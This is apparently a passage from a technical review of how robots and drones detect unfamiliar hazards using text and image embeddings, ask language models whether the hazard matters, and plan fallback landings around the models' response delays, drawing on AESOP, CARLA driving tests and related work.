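Most of the tests used the five closest matches instead of one, which is called top-5 scoring. Sinha and colleagues also tried one, three and ten matches, and the Mahalanobis distance. Once the library covered all the normal concepts, the choice of scoring method changed accuracy by no more than about five percentage points for three of the four embedding models. With few stored examples, the single closest match and the Mahalanobis distance did worse for most models.

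Setting $\alpha = 0.95$ allows a 5% false-alarm rate, which at two checks a second comes to 360 false alarms an hour. AESOP can tolerate more of these than a monitor that brakes at every alarm, because each one causes only a query to the large model and a temporary slowdown.

On the real quadrotor, Sinha and colleagues changed this method in two ways. They filled the library with every combination of up to four of the objects that the drone had detected on its recording flights, which fills gaps with little extra work. They also set the threshold at a value that caught at least 90% of the anomalies in a second recording, which contained unfamiliar objects and obstructed landing pads. This report still counts the method as zero-shot because no model weights changed, although someone had to stage anomalies to set the threshold.

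The combined library can also miss semantic anomalies, because it treats every combination of familiar things as normal. The monitor can still catch such an anomaly if the object detector describes the odd relation in a single phrase. The quadrotor's detector did this with phrases such as "on the red box", which let the monitor distinguish a drone on the ground from one on the landing pad.

### Scenes written as text

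To test the detector without errors from a vision system, Sinha and colleagues wrote scenes as text. Each scene listed at most three objects, and they counted the distinct "concepts" among them. "Ice", "helipad" and "icy helipad" count as three concepts.

| Robot | Scenarios | Normal example | Anomalous example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot sorting items on a conveyor belt | 1,551 | a package | a leaking bleach bottle |
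| Self-driving taxi | 840 | a bus | a traffic light on a truck |
| Air taxi that takes off and lands vertically | 18,400 | a flying bird | a large swarming flock of birds |

When they enlarged the library by drawing more normal scenes at random, accuracy rose quickly and then flattened. Accuracy rose steadily when they instead increased the share of distinct normal concepts that the library covered. This is because a random sample soon contains the common concepts, and further scenes mostly repeat them. The results suggest that an hour of data from a new setting improves detection more than many additional hours from a familiar route.

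Coverage mattered most for the air taxi, where normal and anomalous concepts are similar. A swarm of birds can look enough like a single bird to be classed as normal, unless the library also contains other normal flying objects, such as a blimp, that help define the boundary. The following accuracies are for the air taxi with nearly all normal concepts in the library.

| Method | Parameters | Accuracy |
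|---|---|---|
| Mistral embeddings | 7.11 billion | 0.94 |
| MPNet embeddings | 110 million | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | undisclosed | 0.86 |
| OpenAI Ada 002 embeddings | undisclosed | 0.85 |
| GPT-4, answering at once | undisclosed | 0.75 |

MPNet came within a percentage point of a model 64 times its size. Across the three settings, it often beat OpenAI's embedding models and BERT-large, an older language model with 336 million parameters. Training mattered more than size, and the comparison with BERT-base shows this most clearly because the two models share a size and an architecture, but only MPNet had been trained to produce embeddings. When Sinha and colleagues scored the detectors across all possible thresholds, MPNet ranked near the top and the BERT models ranked last.

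The advantage over GPT-4 is harder to interpret. The embedding detector had access to the robot's normal experience, while GPT-4 had only a general description of the task. GPT-4 had to classify one bird as routine and a flock as anomalous without being given that distinction, which the researchers had chosen themselves. Sinha and colleagues argue that the whole record couldn't practically be put into GPT-4's prompt because of its limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. But their results show that distinct concepts matter more than the number of observations, and a list of concepts would have been much shorter. They didn't try giving GPT-4 such a list, so the test shows that information about what is normal for a robot is useful, but not that embeddings are the best way to use it.

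### Who received the right answer in the driving test

The CARLA drives with fake stop signs and traffic lights on trucks were a harder test because the monitor had to start from camera images and the scenes had more objects. Sinha and colleagues again used top-5 scoring and a library of normal frames.

| Method | Input | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral embeddings | corrected descriptions | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
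| GPT-4V, reasoning first | image | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| CLIP embeddings | image | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4V, answering at once | image | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| MPNet embeddings | corrected descriptions | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| The 2023 LLM monitor | OWL-ViT's descriptions | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4, answering at once | OWL-ViT's descriptions | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.78 |

The three embedding methods all have a false positive rate of 0.05 because the threshold was set to produce that rate. They differ in how many anomalies they caught, and the small model caught far fewer than the others.

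Mistral has a higher accuracy in the table than the much more expensive GPT-4V, but only the text embedding models received corrected descriptions. Sinha and colleagues deleted OWL-ViT's false detections and inserted the anomaly wherever OWL-ViT had missed it. They say they wanted to represent a mature system with reliable object detection. In an appendix, they report that with OWL-ViT's raw output, Mistral's accuracy was at best 0.70, far below GPT-4V's 0.90.

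A fairer comparison is possible with figures from the 2023 experiment, in which Elhafsi and colleagues also gave their LLM correct descriptions. On the fake stop signs, the trucks and the ordinary drives, it caught every anomaly with an FPR of about 0.08. That gives a balanced accuracy of

$$\frac{1.00 + (1 - 0.08)}{2} = 0.96$$

against 0.95 for Mistral. The 2023 figure benefits from the lenient rule that one alarm per interval is enough, so a difference of 0.01 means nothing. Still, when both methods read accurate descriptions, comparing embeddings seems to be about as good as prompting a large model, and no better. The case for embeddings therefore rests mainly on their low cost, which is a strong case for a robot that must check its surroundings several times a second.

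MPNet's accuracy fell as the number of objects in a scene grew, while Mistral's stayed about the same, which likely explains MPNet's weaker result. (MPNet recovered at seven or eight objects, but few scenes were that crowded and most of those were normal.) One embedding has to summarize the entire list of objects, and a single odd item probably changes that summary less when the list is long. The text-only scenes had at most three objects, which helps explain why the two models seemed equal there. Appendix F also describes MPNet with corrected descriptions as similar to Mistral with raw ones, which would put MPNet's accuracy nearer to 0.70 than to the 0.82 in the main table. The appendix and the table may measure accuracy differently, but either way, the claim that small embedding models are sufficient holds only for short descriptions, not for busy streets.

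Another group tested AESOP's detector on a problem that words describe poorly. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, ran it with MPNet on 240 recorded runs of a real crane, 160 of which included a weakened motor or a blow to the load. They translated the crane's movements into phrases such as "slewing left slowly", using five categories of speed. The detector's average precision, which summarizes how reliable the alarms are across all thresholds, was 0.47 with motion-capture measurements and 0.24 with cameras alone, compared with 0.17 for random alarms. Their own model, which predicts the crane's next movement and measures how wrong the prediction was, scored 0.93 with motion capture and 0.77 with cameras alone.

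Beddow and colleagues blame both the small embedding model and the information lost in converting to text. They didn't test a larger embedding model, but the loss of information seems the more likely cause. A motor that runs at 75% of its normal speed may well stay in the same speed category, in which case no embedding model could detect the change. These faults are not semantic anomalies, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier tests, but a robot with this detector still needs separate monitoring of its mechanics.

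### Deciding whether the new thing matters

After the detector raises an alarm, a person or another system must decide whether to act. Sinha and colleagues gave language models the anomalies from the air taxi scenes and asked whether the aircraft should continue or choose a fallback. For example, a plane on a known flight path counted as harmless and a fighter jet as dangerous. Here, the TPR is the share of dangerous anomalies for which the model chose a fallback, and the FPR is the share of harmless anomalies for which it did.

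| Model | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, answering at once | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering at once | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning first | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4, answering at once | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Llama 2 scored 0.52, close to guessing, while GPT-4 scored 0.90. Part of that gap arose because GPT-4 could reason about each object before answering, while Llama 2 had to answer in a single token (a word or part of one). GPT-4 scored 0.79 when it also answered at once, so about 0.27 of the gap came from the model and 0.11 from the reasoning.

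Without reasoning first, GPT-3.5 caught nearly every danger but also chose a fallback for just over half of the harmless anomalies. Reasoning nearly halved those false alarms but made the model miss more dangers. For GPT-4, reasoning cut the share of missed dangers from about a third to 11%. In the warehouse scenes, GPT-4 made no mistakes, while GPT-3.5 chose a fallback for 73% of the harmless anomalies, or 52% when it reasoned first.

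Size therefore mattered more for judging danger than for detecting novelty, at least with short text descriptions. A 110-million-parameter model detected novelty almost as well as a 7-billion-parameter one, but a 7-billion-parameter model was nearly useless at judging danger. This is plausible, because the detector can compare a scene with the normal examples in its library, whereas the judge has to rely on its training to recognize that fighter jets are a problem. The evidence is thin, though, because only one small judge was tested, and only without reasoning, and Llama 2 differs from GPT-4 in training as well as size.

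The errors of the two stages also add up, because even a better judge can't recover an anomaly that the detector missed. If the detector caught 95% of dangerous anomalies and the judge recognized 89% of those, the robot would act on about 85% of all dangerous anomalies, assuming that the errors are independent.

### Small, but not distilled

MPNet is small and fast enough to run on the quadrotor's onboard computer, but its makers did not distill it from any of the large models in these comparisons, so its results are not evidence that GPT-4 can be shrunk to fit on a drone. *MPNet* (2020) predates all of those models. Its common embedding version was trained on about a billion pairs of related sentences, as *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation on Semantic Similarity* (2023) describes. The training was contrastive, meaning it pulled the embeddings of matching sentences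 together and pushed others apart.

The larger embedding model has the closer connection to GPT-4. For their Mistral model, Sinha and colleagues cite *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2024), which fine-tunes Mistral 7B partly on examples written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Recent advances in text embedding* (2024) puts the full training set at about 1.8 million examples, including examples from 13 public datasets. This training still isn't distillation in the sense used here, because Mistral learned to embed the texts GPT-4 wrote rather than to reproduce its answers.

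The rankings are out of date, since Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4V have all had several generations of successors. The scores of 0.52 for a small judge and 0.90 for a large one are little guide to how current models of either size would perform. The finding about the library is likely to last, because a newer model still has no access to a particular robot's past observations unless someone supplies them.

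### The same road and a new one

Embedding the image directly avoids the object detector and its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tried this with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions so that an image and its description receive similar embeddings. CLIP reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90, the same as GPT-4V with reasoning, without anyone having to correct descriptions.

However, the library contained normal frames from the same routes on which the anomalies later appeared, as it might for a car on its daily commute. When Sinha and colleagues removed those routes from the library, so that every anomaly appeared on an unfamiliar road, CLIP's FPR rose from 0.05 to 0.57. At two checks a second, this would be more than one false alarm every second. The TPR also rose, from 0.86 to 0.99, but only because CLIP now flagged most scenes, and balanced accuracy fell to 0.71.

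Sinha and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's embeddings, which represent how a scene looks as well as what it means. A new street looks different even if nothing on it is unusual. They say the text-based detectors avoid this problem, because a description of a stop sign stays the same from one street to the next, but their figures only partly support this. Mistral's FPR rose from 0.05 to 0.19 on the new routes, and MPNet's balanced accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.72. Text is clearly more robust than images here, but performance still gets worse on new routes, presumably because they also contain new combinations of objects.

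The way AESOP sets its threshold may have made the problem worse. Leaving one frame out of a video still leaves the frame from half a second earlier, which looks almost the same, so the leave-one-out scores and the threshold are very low. On a new route no frame has such a close neighbor, so the scores of ordinary scenes exceed the threshold. This would affect CLIP more than the text models, since images differ between streets even where the descriptions match.

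### A score for every object

Ronecker and colleagues changed the method when they tested image embeddings on the CARLA scenes in 2025. To set the threshold, they scored each normal frame against frames from other drives only. They also replaced the single embedding per image with many local ones, so that the monitor can show where in the image the anomaly is.

Their encoder, DINOv2, learned from 142 million images without labels or captions. It divides an image into 256 patches and gives each an embedding of 384 numbers. The monitor then compares every patch $p$ with all the patches $r$ in a library $\mathcal{M}$ of normal ones. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) writes out the same step for DINOv2:

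$$d(p) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{M}} \left( 1 - \frac{p^\top r}{\lVert p \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert} \right)$$

Ronecker and colleagues' printed formula instead takes the best match over all patches in the image, so one familiar piece of road would make the entire scene look normal. This is probably a notation error, because their heatmaps show a separate score for each patch.

They tested two variants. The patch variant uses the grid as it is. The object variant finds objects with OWLv2, a successor to OWL-ViT, and then traces their outlines with the SAM2 model. It averages the embeddings of all patches inside each outline and compares the average with those of normal objects. In both variants, a filter deletes flagged regions below a minimum size, because small isolated spots are usually noise.

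In the results below, F1 is a combined score for precision and the TPR. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | TPR | FPR | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Patches | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Patches, filtered | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Objects | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Objects, filtered | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

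Ronecker and colleagues conclude that the filtered object variant matches GPT-4o. Its F1 score was slightly higher and its balanced accuracy was the same, but it caught a third more of the anomalous frames and raised false alarms nearly six times as often. The patch variant was no better than chance, even with the filter.

The filter raised the object variant's TPR from 0.37 to 0.44, even though it can only remove alarms. This is probably because a detection counts only if the flagged area overlaps sufficiently with the true one, and deleting stray regions improves the overlap. GPT-4o answers in text and can't have faced this requirement, so the comparison if anything put the embedding methods at a disadvantage. On the other hand, Ronecker and colleagues chose the score threshold and the minimum region size "empirically", which may have helped their methods if the anomalous scenes influenced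 the choice.

Results varied considerably by type of anomaly. On the trucks carrying traffic lights, the filtered object variant flagged 54% of anomalous frames and GPT-4o flagged 30%. On strange objects such as elephants and boats, GPT-4o flagged 62%, the patch variant 57% and the object variant 37%. Both approaches largely failed on the billboards, where the object variant flagged 17% and GPT-4o 12%.

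This pattern suggests that the embeddings mostly detect unfamiliar appearance. The strange objects were absent from the library, whereas billboards and stop signs appeared in it. In one truck scene, the patch variant flagged only the Cybertruck, which was missing from the library, and ignored the traffic light it carried. The false alarms also involved unfamiliar appearance, such as an unusual building or a clump of vegetation. The object variant did better on trucks because one outline can include both the truck and its cargo. However, it had trouble with CARLA's rendered images, in which OWLv2 often detected one streetlight several times. SAM2 then cut the streetlight into fragments that resembled nothing in the library.

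DINOv2 also differs from MPNet in its origins. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) reports that DINOv2's developers trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters and distilled smaller models from it. Ronecker and colleagues' embeddings have 384 numbers, which suggests that they used one of the smaller models. If so, their encoder was distilled from a larger vision encoder, not from a model like GPT-4o. They present the complete monitor as a step toward real-time detection but give no timings, and the object variant has to run three models on every frame.

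Ronecker and colleagues suspect that looking at patches or objects in isolation discards the context that makes a combination odd, and they propose representing the scene as a graph of related objects. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) extends the comparison over time by tracking distances from one moment to the next, so that engineers can write rules about a sequence of observations. The basic test has become standard. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) uses the distance to the nearest stored image to monitor a robot reaching for a door handle, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) includes top-k scoring, with CLIP among other encoders, as a baseline for newer monitors.

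## Flying a quadrotor while a slow model decides

AESOP's embedding detector can only detect that a scene is unfamiliar. A large language model then decides whether the drone should continue or land elsewhere, and the drone keeps moving while the model generates its answer. AESOP also has a flight controller that accounts for this delay in its plans, so that the drone can still act on the decision when it arrives.

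### How far the drone flies before it gets an answer

Sinha and colleagues (2024) measured the delays on a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots. The two GPT models ran in the cloud and reasoned before answering, while everything else ran on the Orin. The last column shows how far the drone would fly during each mean delay at 2.5 m/s, its average speed in one of the simulated flights.

| Component | Mean time | Standard deviation | Distance at 2.5 m/s |
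|---|---|---|---|
| Flight planner | 0.023 s | 0.019 s | 0.06 m |
| OWL-ViT object detector | 0.025 s | 0.002 s | 0.06 m |
| MPNet embedding | 0.028 s | 0.005 s | 0.07 m |
| Mistral embedding | 0.32 s | 0.08 s | 0.8 m |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning first | 3.10 s | 0.85 s | 7.8 m |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 18.88 s | 3.92 s | 47 m |

The fast detector runs OWL-ViT and MPNet, which together take 0.053 s, so the drone moves about 0.13 m before an alarm. It would then fly another 7.8 m before GPT-3.5 returned an output. With GPT-4 it would fly 47 m, so a drone 20 m from a burning landing pad would reach the pad before the output arrived.

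With MPNet, detection, embedding and planning take 0.076 s in total, which fits within the 0.1 s time step of the simulated drone's planner. With Mistral, they would take 0.37 s, nearly four steps. Mistral was the more accurate detector in busy driving scenes, so choosing MPNet for speed may reduce accuracy.

Model size explains only part of these differences. Mistral has about 7 billion parameters but takes a third of a second, because it produces an embedding instead of generating text. Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, ran the smaller Qwen3-4B on the same type of computer to interpret signs for a simulated indoor robot. The model's reasoning, limited to 256 tokens, took about 26 s, some 80 times as long as Mistral's embedding. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but most of the gap comes from generating the reasoning one token at a time.

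### Keeping a second plan ready

The controller uses model predictive control (MPC). Many times a second, it uses equations for the drone's motion to predict where different sequences of commands would take it over the next few seconds. Among the sequences that respect limits on speed, position and thrust, it selects the one that minimizes a quantity such as the distance left to the landing pad. The drone carries out only the first command, then the controller measures where the drone is and plans again.

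Ordinary MPC computes one plan, which may lead to a state with no safe option. In *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*, Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019) therefore had a car also compute a second plan for a possible emergency. On a left turn that might be icy, the car left its prescribed path to approach more cautiously, which significantly reduced the consequences when there was ice. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (Alsterda and Gerdes, 2021) explains that both plans must begin with the same command, so the car's next action is also a valid start to the emergency plan.

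The plans need to share only one command if the car finds out immediately which plan it needs, and more if it finds out later. Planners of this kind already existed for traffic, where a car has to wait to see what another driver will do. *An Efficient Risk-aware Branch MPC for Automated Driving* (2024) describes one that computes a tree of trajectories, with a common trunk and a branch for each way the other vehicles might behave.

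AESOP takes its other main component from *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* by Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023). They observed that a fallback can itself be dangerous, for example if a drone immediately lands in a tree or on a road. Their planner always keeps a route open to a recovery region, a set of states in which the robot can remain safely. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a state because it no longer needs an obstacle detector to avoid mid-air collisions.

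### The plan tree

At each time step, AESOP computes one nominal trajectory, numbered 0, and one recovery trajectory for each recovery region in a set $\mathcal{Y}$. Slightly simplified, the problem it solves is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize} \quad & C(x^0, u^0) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x^i_{k+1} = f(x^i_k, u^i_k), \quad x^i_0 = x_{\text{now}} \\
& x^i_k \in \mathcal{X}, \quad u^i_k \in \mathcal{U} \\
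& x^i_{T+1} \in \mathcal{X}^i_R \quad \text{for every } i \in \mathcal{Y} \\
& u^i_0 = u^0_0 \quad \text{for every } i \in \mathcal{Y} \\
& u^i_k = u^j_k \quad \text{for } k = 0, \dots, K \text{ and every } i, j \in \mathcal{Y}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x^i_k$ is the drone's predicted state $k$ steps ahead on trajectory $i$, and $u^i_k$ is the command at that step. The first two lines of constraints make every trajectory satisfy the equations of motion $f$, start from the drone's current state and stay within the limits $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{U}$. The third line makes each recovery trajectory end in its own region $\mathcal{X}^i_R$. The cost $C$ depends only on the nominal trajectory, so the recovery trajectories have to be possible but needn't be efficient.

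The last two constraints require trajectories to share commands. All trajectories share their first command, so the drone can follow its nominal plan for one step without losing the recovery plans. The recovery trajectories also share their commands for the first $K$ steps, where $K$ is the longest time the language model may take to answer.

The controller then works in three phases:

1. In normal flight, it solves this problem at every step and applies the first nominal command.
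2. When the detector raises an alarm, the language model receives the scene and the list of regions in $\mathcal{Y}$. The controller keeps replanning for those same regions, and after $k$ steps it reduces the shared stretch to $K-k$ and the planning horizon to $T-k$.
3. When the answer arrives, the controller drops the other branches and flies to the chosen region. If the model finds the anomaly harmless, the drone returns to normal flight.

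The drone usually slows down during the second phase, even though no rule requires it to, because at low speed it can still reach any of several nearby regions.

In the simulation, plans covered 4 s and $K$ was 1.5 s, so the drone had 2.5 s after the branches split to reach whichever region the model chose. At the speed limit of 1.5 m/s per axis, it could travel at most 3.75 m along each axis in that time. If the shared stretch had lasted 3.10 s, the mean delay of GPT-3.5, only 0.9 s would have remained, enough for 1.35 m. A longer delay therefore requires longer plans or leaves fewer regions within reach.

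### What the theorem guarantees

Sinha and colleagues (2024) prove that this procedure works under four assumptions:

- At the start, the planner can find a valid tree with at least one recovery region.
- The controller knows the drone's state and exactly how it responds to commands.
- Engineers have supplied the recovery regions, and the drone can stay inside each one indefinitely. (Later systems let a model propose places to go instead.)
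- The language model answers within $K$ steps.

The drone then always respects its limits and can always reach at least one region. If the model picks one of the regions on its list, the drone reaches it within $T+1$ steps of the alarm (4.1 s in the simulation) and stays there.

The proof reuses old plans to show that a valid plan now guarantees one at the next step. If the drone has a valid plan to a region and carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is still valid. Since the drone can stay in the region, adding a command at the end to keep it there restores the plan to full length. After an alarm, the drone flies only the commands that all the recovery plans share, so every region on the list is still reachable when the answer arrives.

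During normal flight, however, this argument guarantees only that one region remains available. If two recovery plans share their first $K$ commands, they share only $K-1$ after the drone executes one, and the planner may not find a new pair that shares $K$. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this, although they found that several regions remained available in their tests. If only one region is left when the alarm comes, the language model can choose only between going there and continuing as planned.

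The theorem doesn't guarantee that the detector or the model is correct. If the detector misses an anomaly, the drone continues as normal, and if the model picks a bad landing site, AESOP will reliably fly the drone there.

Sinha and colleagues (2023) were in some respects more cautious than AESOP. They planned for disturbances and for errors in the robot's estimate of its own state, and they calibrated their detector on trial runs in the new conditions. Their guarantee therefore also covers missed detections, up to a chosen probability, but only for perception errors that engineers can measure in trials. AESOP's guarantee is narrower, but it addresses a broader problem that includes hazards nobody anticipated, such as a fire on a landing pad.

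### Five hundred simulated flights

To test the planner, Sinha and colleagues (2024) simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random time between 1 and 4 s after the start. The drone started at rest from a random position and headed for a fixed goal. It had four recovery regions: two grassy fields, a rooftop and a parking lot. At each step, the planner tried different combinations of at least two regions and kept the combination with the lowest cost. The scenes were text descriptions from the air taxi dataset, so vision errors did not affect the results.

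They compared AESOP with two simpler planners that used the same detector and language model.

| Planner | Keeps recovery plans ready | Allows for the model's delay | Reached the chosen region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive MPC | no | no | 15% |
| Fallback-Safe MPC | yes | no | 23% |
| AESOP | yes | yes | 100% |

Keeping recovery plans ready raised the success rate by only eight percentage points, and allowing for the delay raised it by another 77. One published flight shows why. When the alarm came, the drone under Fallback-Safe MPC could reach the two fields. It kept flying toward its goal while the language model ran, and its planner switched to the regions further along. The model then chose a field the drone could no longer reach, and the drone crash-landed.

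This test is somewhat harsh on Fallback-Safe MPC, whose original version triggers a fallback immediately, without waiting for a language model. The drone in that flight still had a plan to reach other regions just before the answer arrived, and it crashed because it had to follow an out-of-date choice. A simple rule to ignore such a choice and land in a region still within reach might have avoided many crashes, but Sinha and colleagues didn't test one. They also didn't test a drone that brakes and hovers until the model's answer arrives, which is the obvious alternative for a quadrotor, though not for an aircraft that needs forward speed to stay up.

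AESOP's 100% result largely confirms the theorem, since the simulation met most of the theorem's assumptions. It also shows that the method can tolerate some error in its model of the drone, because the planner used simplified linear equations while the simulator used the drone's full dynamics.

The most questionable assumption is the delay of 1.5 s. Sinha and colleagues took it from *REAL* (Tagliabue, Kondo and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to correct a real drone's flight. But *REAL* reports 0.1 to 1 queries a second (1 to 10 s per reply), depending on the network and API usage. In the exchanges it prints, successive queries are 4.6 to 7.9 s apart. Tagliabue and colleagues had also instructed GPT-4 to keep its explanations short, whereas AESOP's model reasons at more length.

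A delay of 1.5 s is close to the best case, and about half the mean delay that Sinha and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5. The simulated drone's plans were only 4 s long, so it couldn't have waited for GPT-4 at all. The theorem still holds for any delay if the plans are long enough and a valid tree exists, but the simulation doesn't show how much a realistic delay would slow the drone, or how often the drone would have no second region within reach.

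### The flights on real hardware

To measure the delay for the real quadrotor, Sinha and colleagues sent 500 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo with the prompt from the experiment. They set $K$ to 4.3 s, the 95th percentile of the response times. They also lengthened the plans to 10 s and kept the drone below 1 m/s. GPT-4's average delay is almost twice the length of these plans, so the drone had to use GPT-3.5, which was worse at judging danger in the air taxi test.

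The drone's task was to land on a red box. It could divert to a blue box or hover in a holding zone. Sinha and colleagues describe four flights:

- With only familiar clutter on the ground, the drone landed on the red box without raising an alarm.
- With another drone on the red box, it pulled back, waited for the answer and landed on the blue box.
- With drones on both boxes, it pulled back in the same way and then flew to the holding zone.
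- With the unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, it slowed down until GPT-3.5 answered, then sped up again and landed.

In the second and third flights, the drone moved the same way until the model returned an answer, because the plans for the blue box and the holding zone began with the same commands.

These flights show that all the parts can run together on a real drone, but they don't provide a success rate. Conditions were also favorable, since a motion-capture system in the room tracked the drone's position. Even so, the controller's assumed knowledge of the drone's state and dynamics wasn't quite accurate, and the drone jumped upward slightly before it landed on the blue box. Sinha and colleagues attribute the jump to a blind spot in the motion capture and to the cushion of air under a drone near a surface, which their equations left out. The jump was harmless, but a similar one near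 a wall or a person might not be.

Each false alarm can also slow the drone until the model answers. At ten checks a second, a false positive rate of 5% would produce one false alarm every two seconds on average if errors were independent. With a mean wait of 3.1 s after each, the drone would spend about 60% of its time waiting. In practice false alarms cluster, which would reduce this figure. But the published algorithm does not remember the model's earlier answers, so a harmless object that stays in view can trigger a new query as soon as the last one ends. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the system could learn from those answers to avoid this.

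### When the answer comes too late

The 4.3 s limit is set so that about one query in 20 takes longer. Sinha and colleagues saw no late answers in their flights, but this is weak evidence because only three flights had an alarm. If each of those three involved one query, the chance of seeing no late answer was about 86%. Over 20 alarms, the chance of at least one late answer would be about 64%.

The algorithm has no rule for this case, and Sinha and colleagues leave it to future work. A default would be fairly easy to add. Every region on the list stays reachable until the $K$ steps run out, so the controller could commit to one chosen in advance. This would keep the drone safe by the planner's criteria, though the chosen region might be the wrong one.

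Other systems do have such a rule. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to choose among paths that a fast planner has generated for a sidewalk robot. If the VLM times out, the robot takes the path that the planner ranked highest. This works because the VLM only adjusts the preference among paths that the planner has already found feasible. The same default would be dangerous if the VLM were supposed to notice that a landing pad is on fire, because the original plan is to land there.

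Iqbal's method doesn't need a limit on the model's delay. The robot predicts how the people around it might move, with a margin that grows the further ahead it predicts. It then calculates the latest moment it can start braking and still stop without coming too close to a wall or a person. It follows its current plan until then, and brakes if it has no new plan that passes the same safety check. In 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never hit anything while moving. But the simulated pedestrians never gave way, and they walked into the stopped robot in 23% of missions. AESOP's theorem doesn't cover moving people, because its limits and recovery regions stay fixed while the model reasons.

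Without such planning, a correct verdict can come too late to be useful. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a mobile robot's anomaly verdicts took between 6 and 51 s, averaging 20 s, and the slower ones typically arrived after the robot had already acted.

### What faster models would change

Roughly, the delay for one query is

$$L \approx L_{\text{network}} + L_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{n}{r}$$

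where $L_{\text{network}}$ is the time spent on the connection, $L_{\text{prompt}}$ is the time needed to process the prompt, $n$ is the number of tokens the model writes and $r$ is the number it writes per second. A faster model reduces $L_{\text{prompt}}$ and increases $r$. It doesn't necessarily reduce $n$, and it has no effect on the network.

A faster model can take longer to answer if it writes more reasoning. In tests by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5 Nano took 22.0 s to choose a path and the larger GPT-5 Mini took 16.6 s. Their token counts imply that Nano wrote about 2,700 tokens and Mini about 1,000, so Nano finished later despite writing roughly twice as fast. Its choices were also further from the path a human operator had taken. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote fewer than 100 tokens, answered in 1.7 s and chose better paths than either.

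Short answers don't work for every task, though. When Iqbal's Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning, the robot entered a closed corridor in 25% of missions, compared with 1% when the model reasoned in full. Judging whether an anomaly is dangerous probably benefits from reasoning too, but less, since reasoning first gave GPT-4 a smaller improvement on the air taxi scenes. Distillation wouldn't necessarily help either, because a small distilled model that writes out the same reasoning still has to produce all those tokens.

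A fast model also has to give usable answers. In *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation*, Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026) flew a simulated drone that slows down while a VLM processes an image and can return to the spot where it took the picture. They damaged half of the visual markers that guided it. The smallest VLM, Moondream 2, answered in 0.70 s but followed the required answer format only 1.4% of the time, and the drone completed 17% of its missions. The largest, Llama 3.2 Vision, took 5.6 s per answer, and the drone completed 79%. Each figure comes from few flights, and the models differ in more than size, but the drone clearly did better with the slower model in this test.

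A cloud model cannot reply faster than the network allows. Peng and colleagues report 1.5 to 3 s of network latency in their field tests, which alone would use up the entire delay allowed in AESOP's simulation. Replies over a cellular connection also often arrived out of order. If the connection drops altogether, no value of $K$ is large enough to cover the delay.

Running the model on the robot removes the need for a network connection but makes $r$ much smaller. Iqbal measured 10.0 tokens a second for Qwen3-4B on the Orin, and 5.9 when the computer was also processing camera images at 30 frames a second, as it would have to on a robot with a fast visual detector. At those speeds, a drone that can wait 1.5 s gets between 9 and 15 tokens, which is enough to name a landing site but not to explain why it is safe.

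## Preparing escape plans before the alarm

AESOP queries its language model only after an alarm, so its controller has to keep several landing sites within reach until the answer arrives. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FORTRESS, which instead does most of the slow reasoning before an emergency. While the robot is operating normally, large models look for places to retreat to and list what could go wrong. After an alarm, only fast computations remain. FORTRESS also finds its own fallback sites, whereas AESOP needs engineers to define them.

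### What the models do in calm flight

Engineers first describe fallback strategies in words, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone or "vacant road shoulders" for a car. Molmo, a VLM that can answer by pointing at places in an image, then marks spots that match the description. In one CARLA scene, it marked seven points when asked for empty, horizontal roofs. The system uses depth measurements to convert each point into a 3D position, which it stores. These points are only candidates, because Molmo sometimes marks a spot next to people or cars and doesn't account for how the drone moves.

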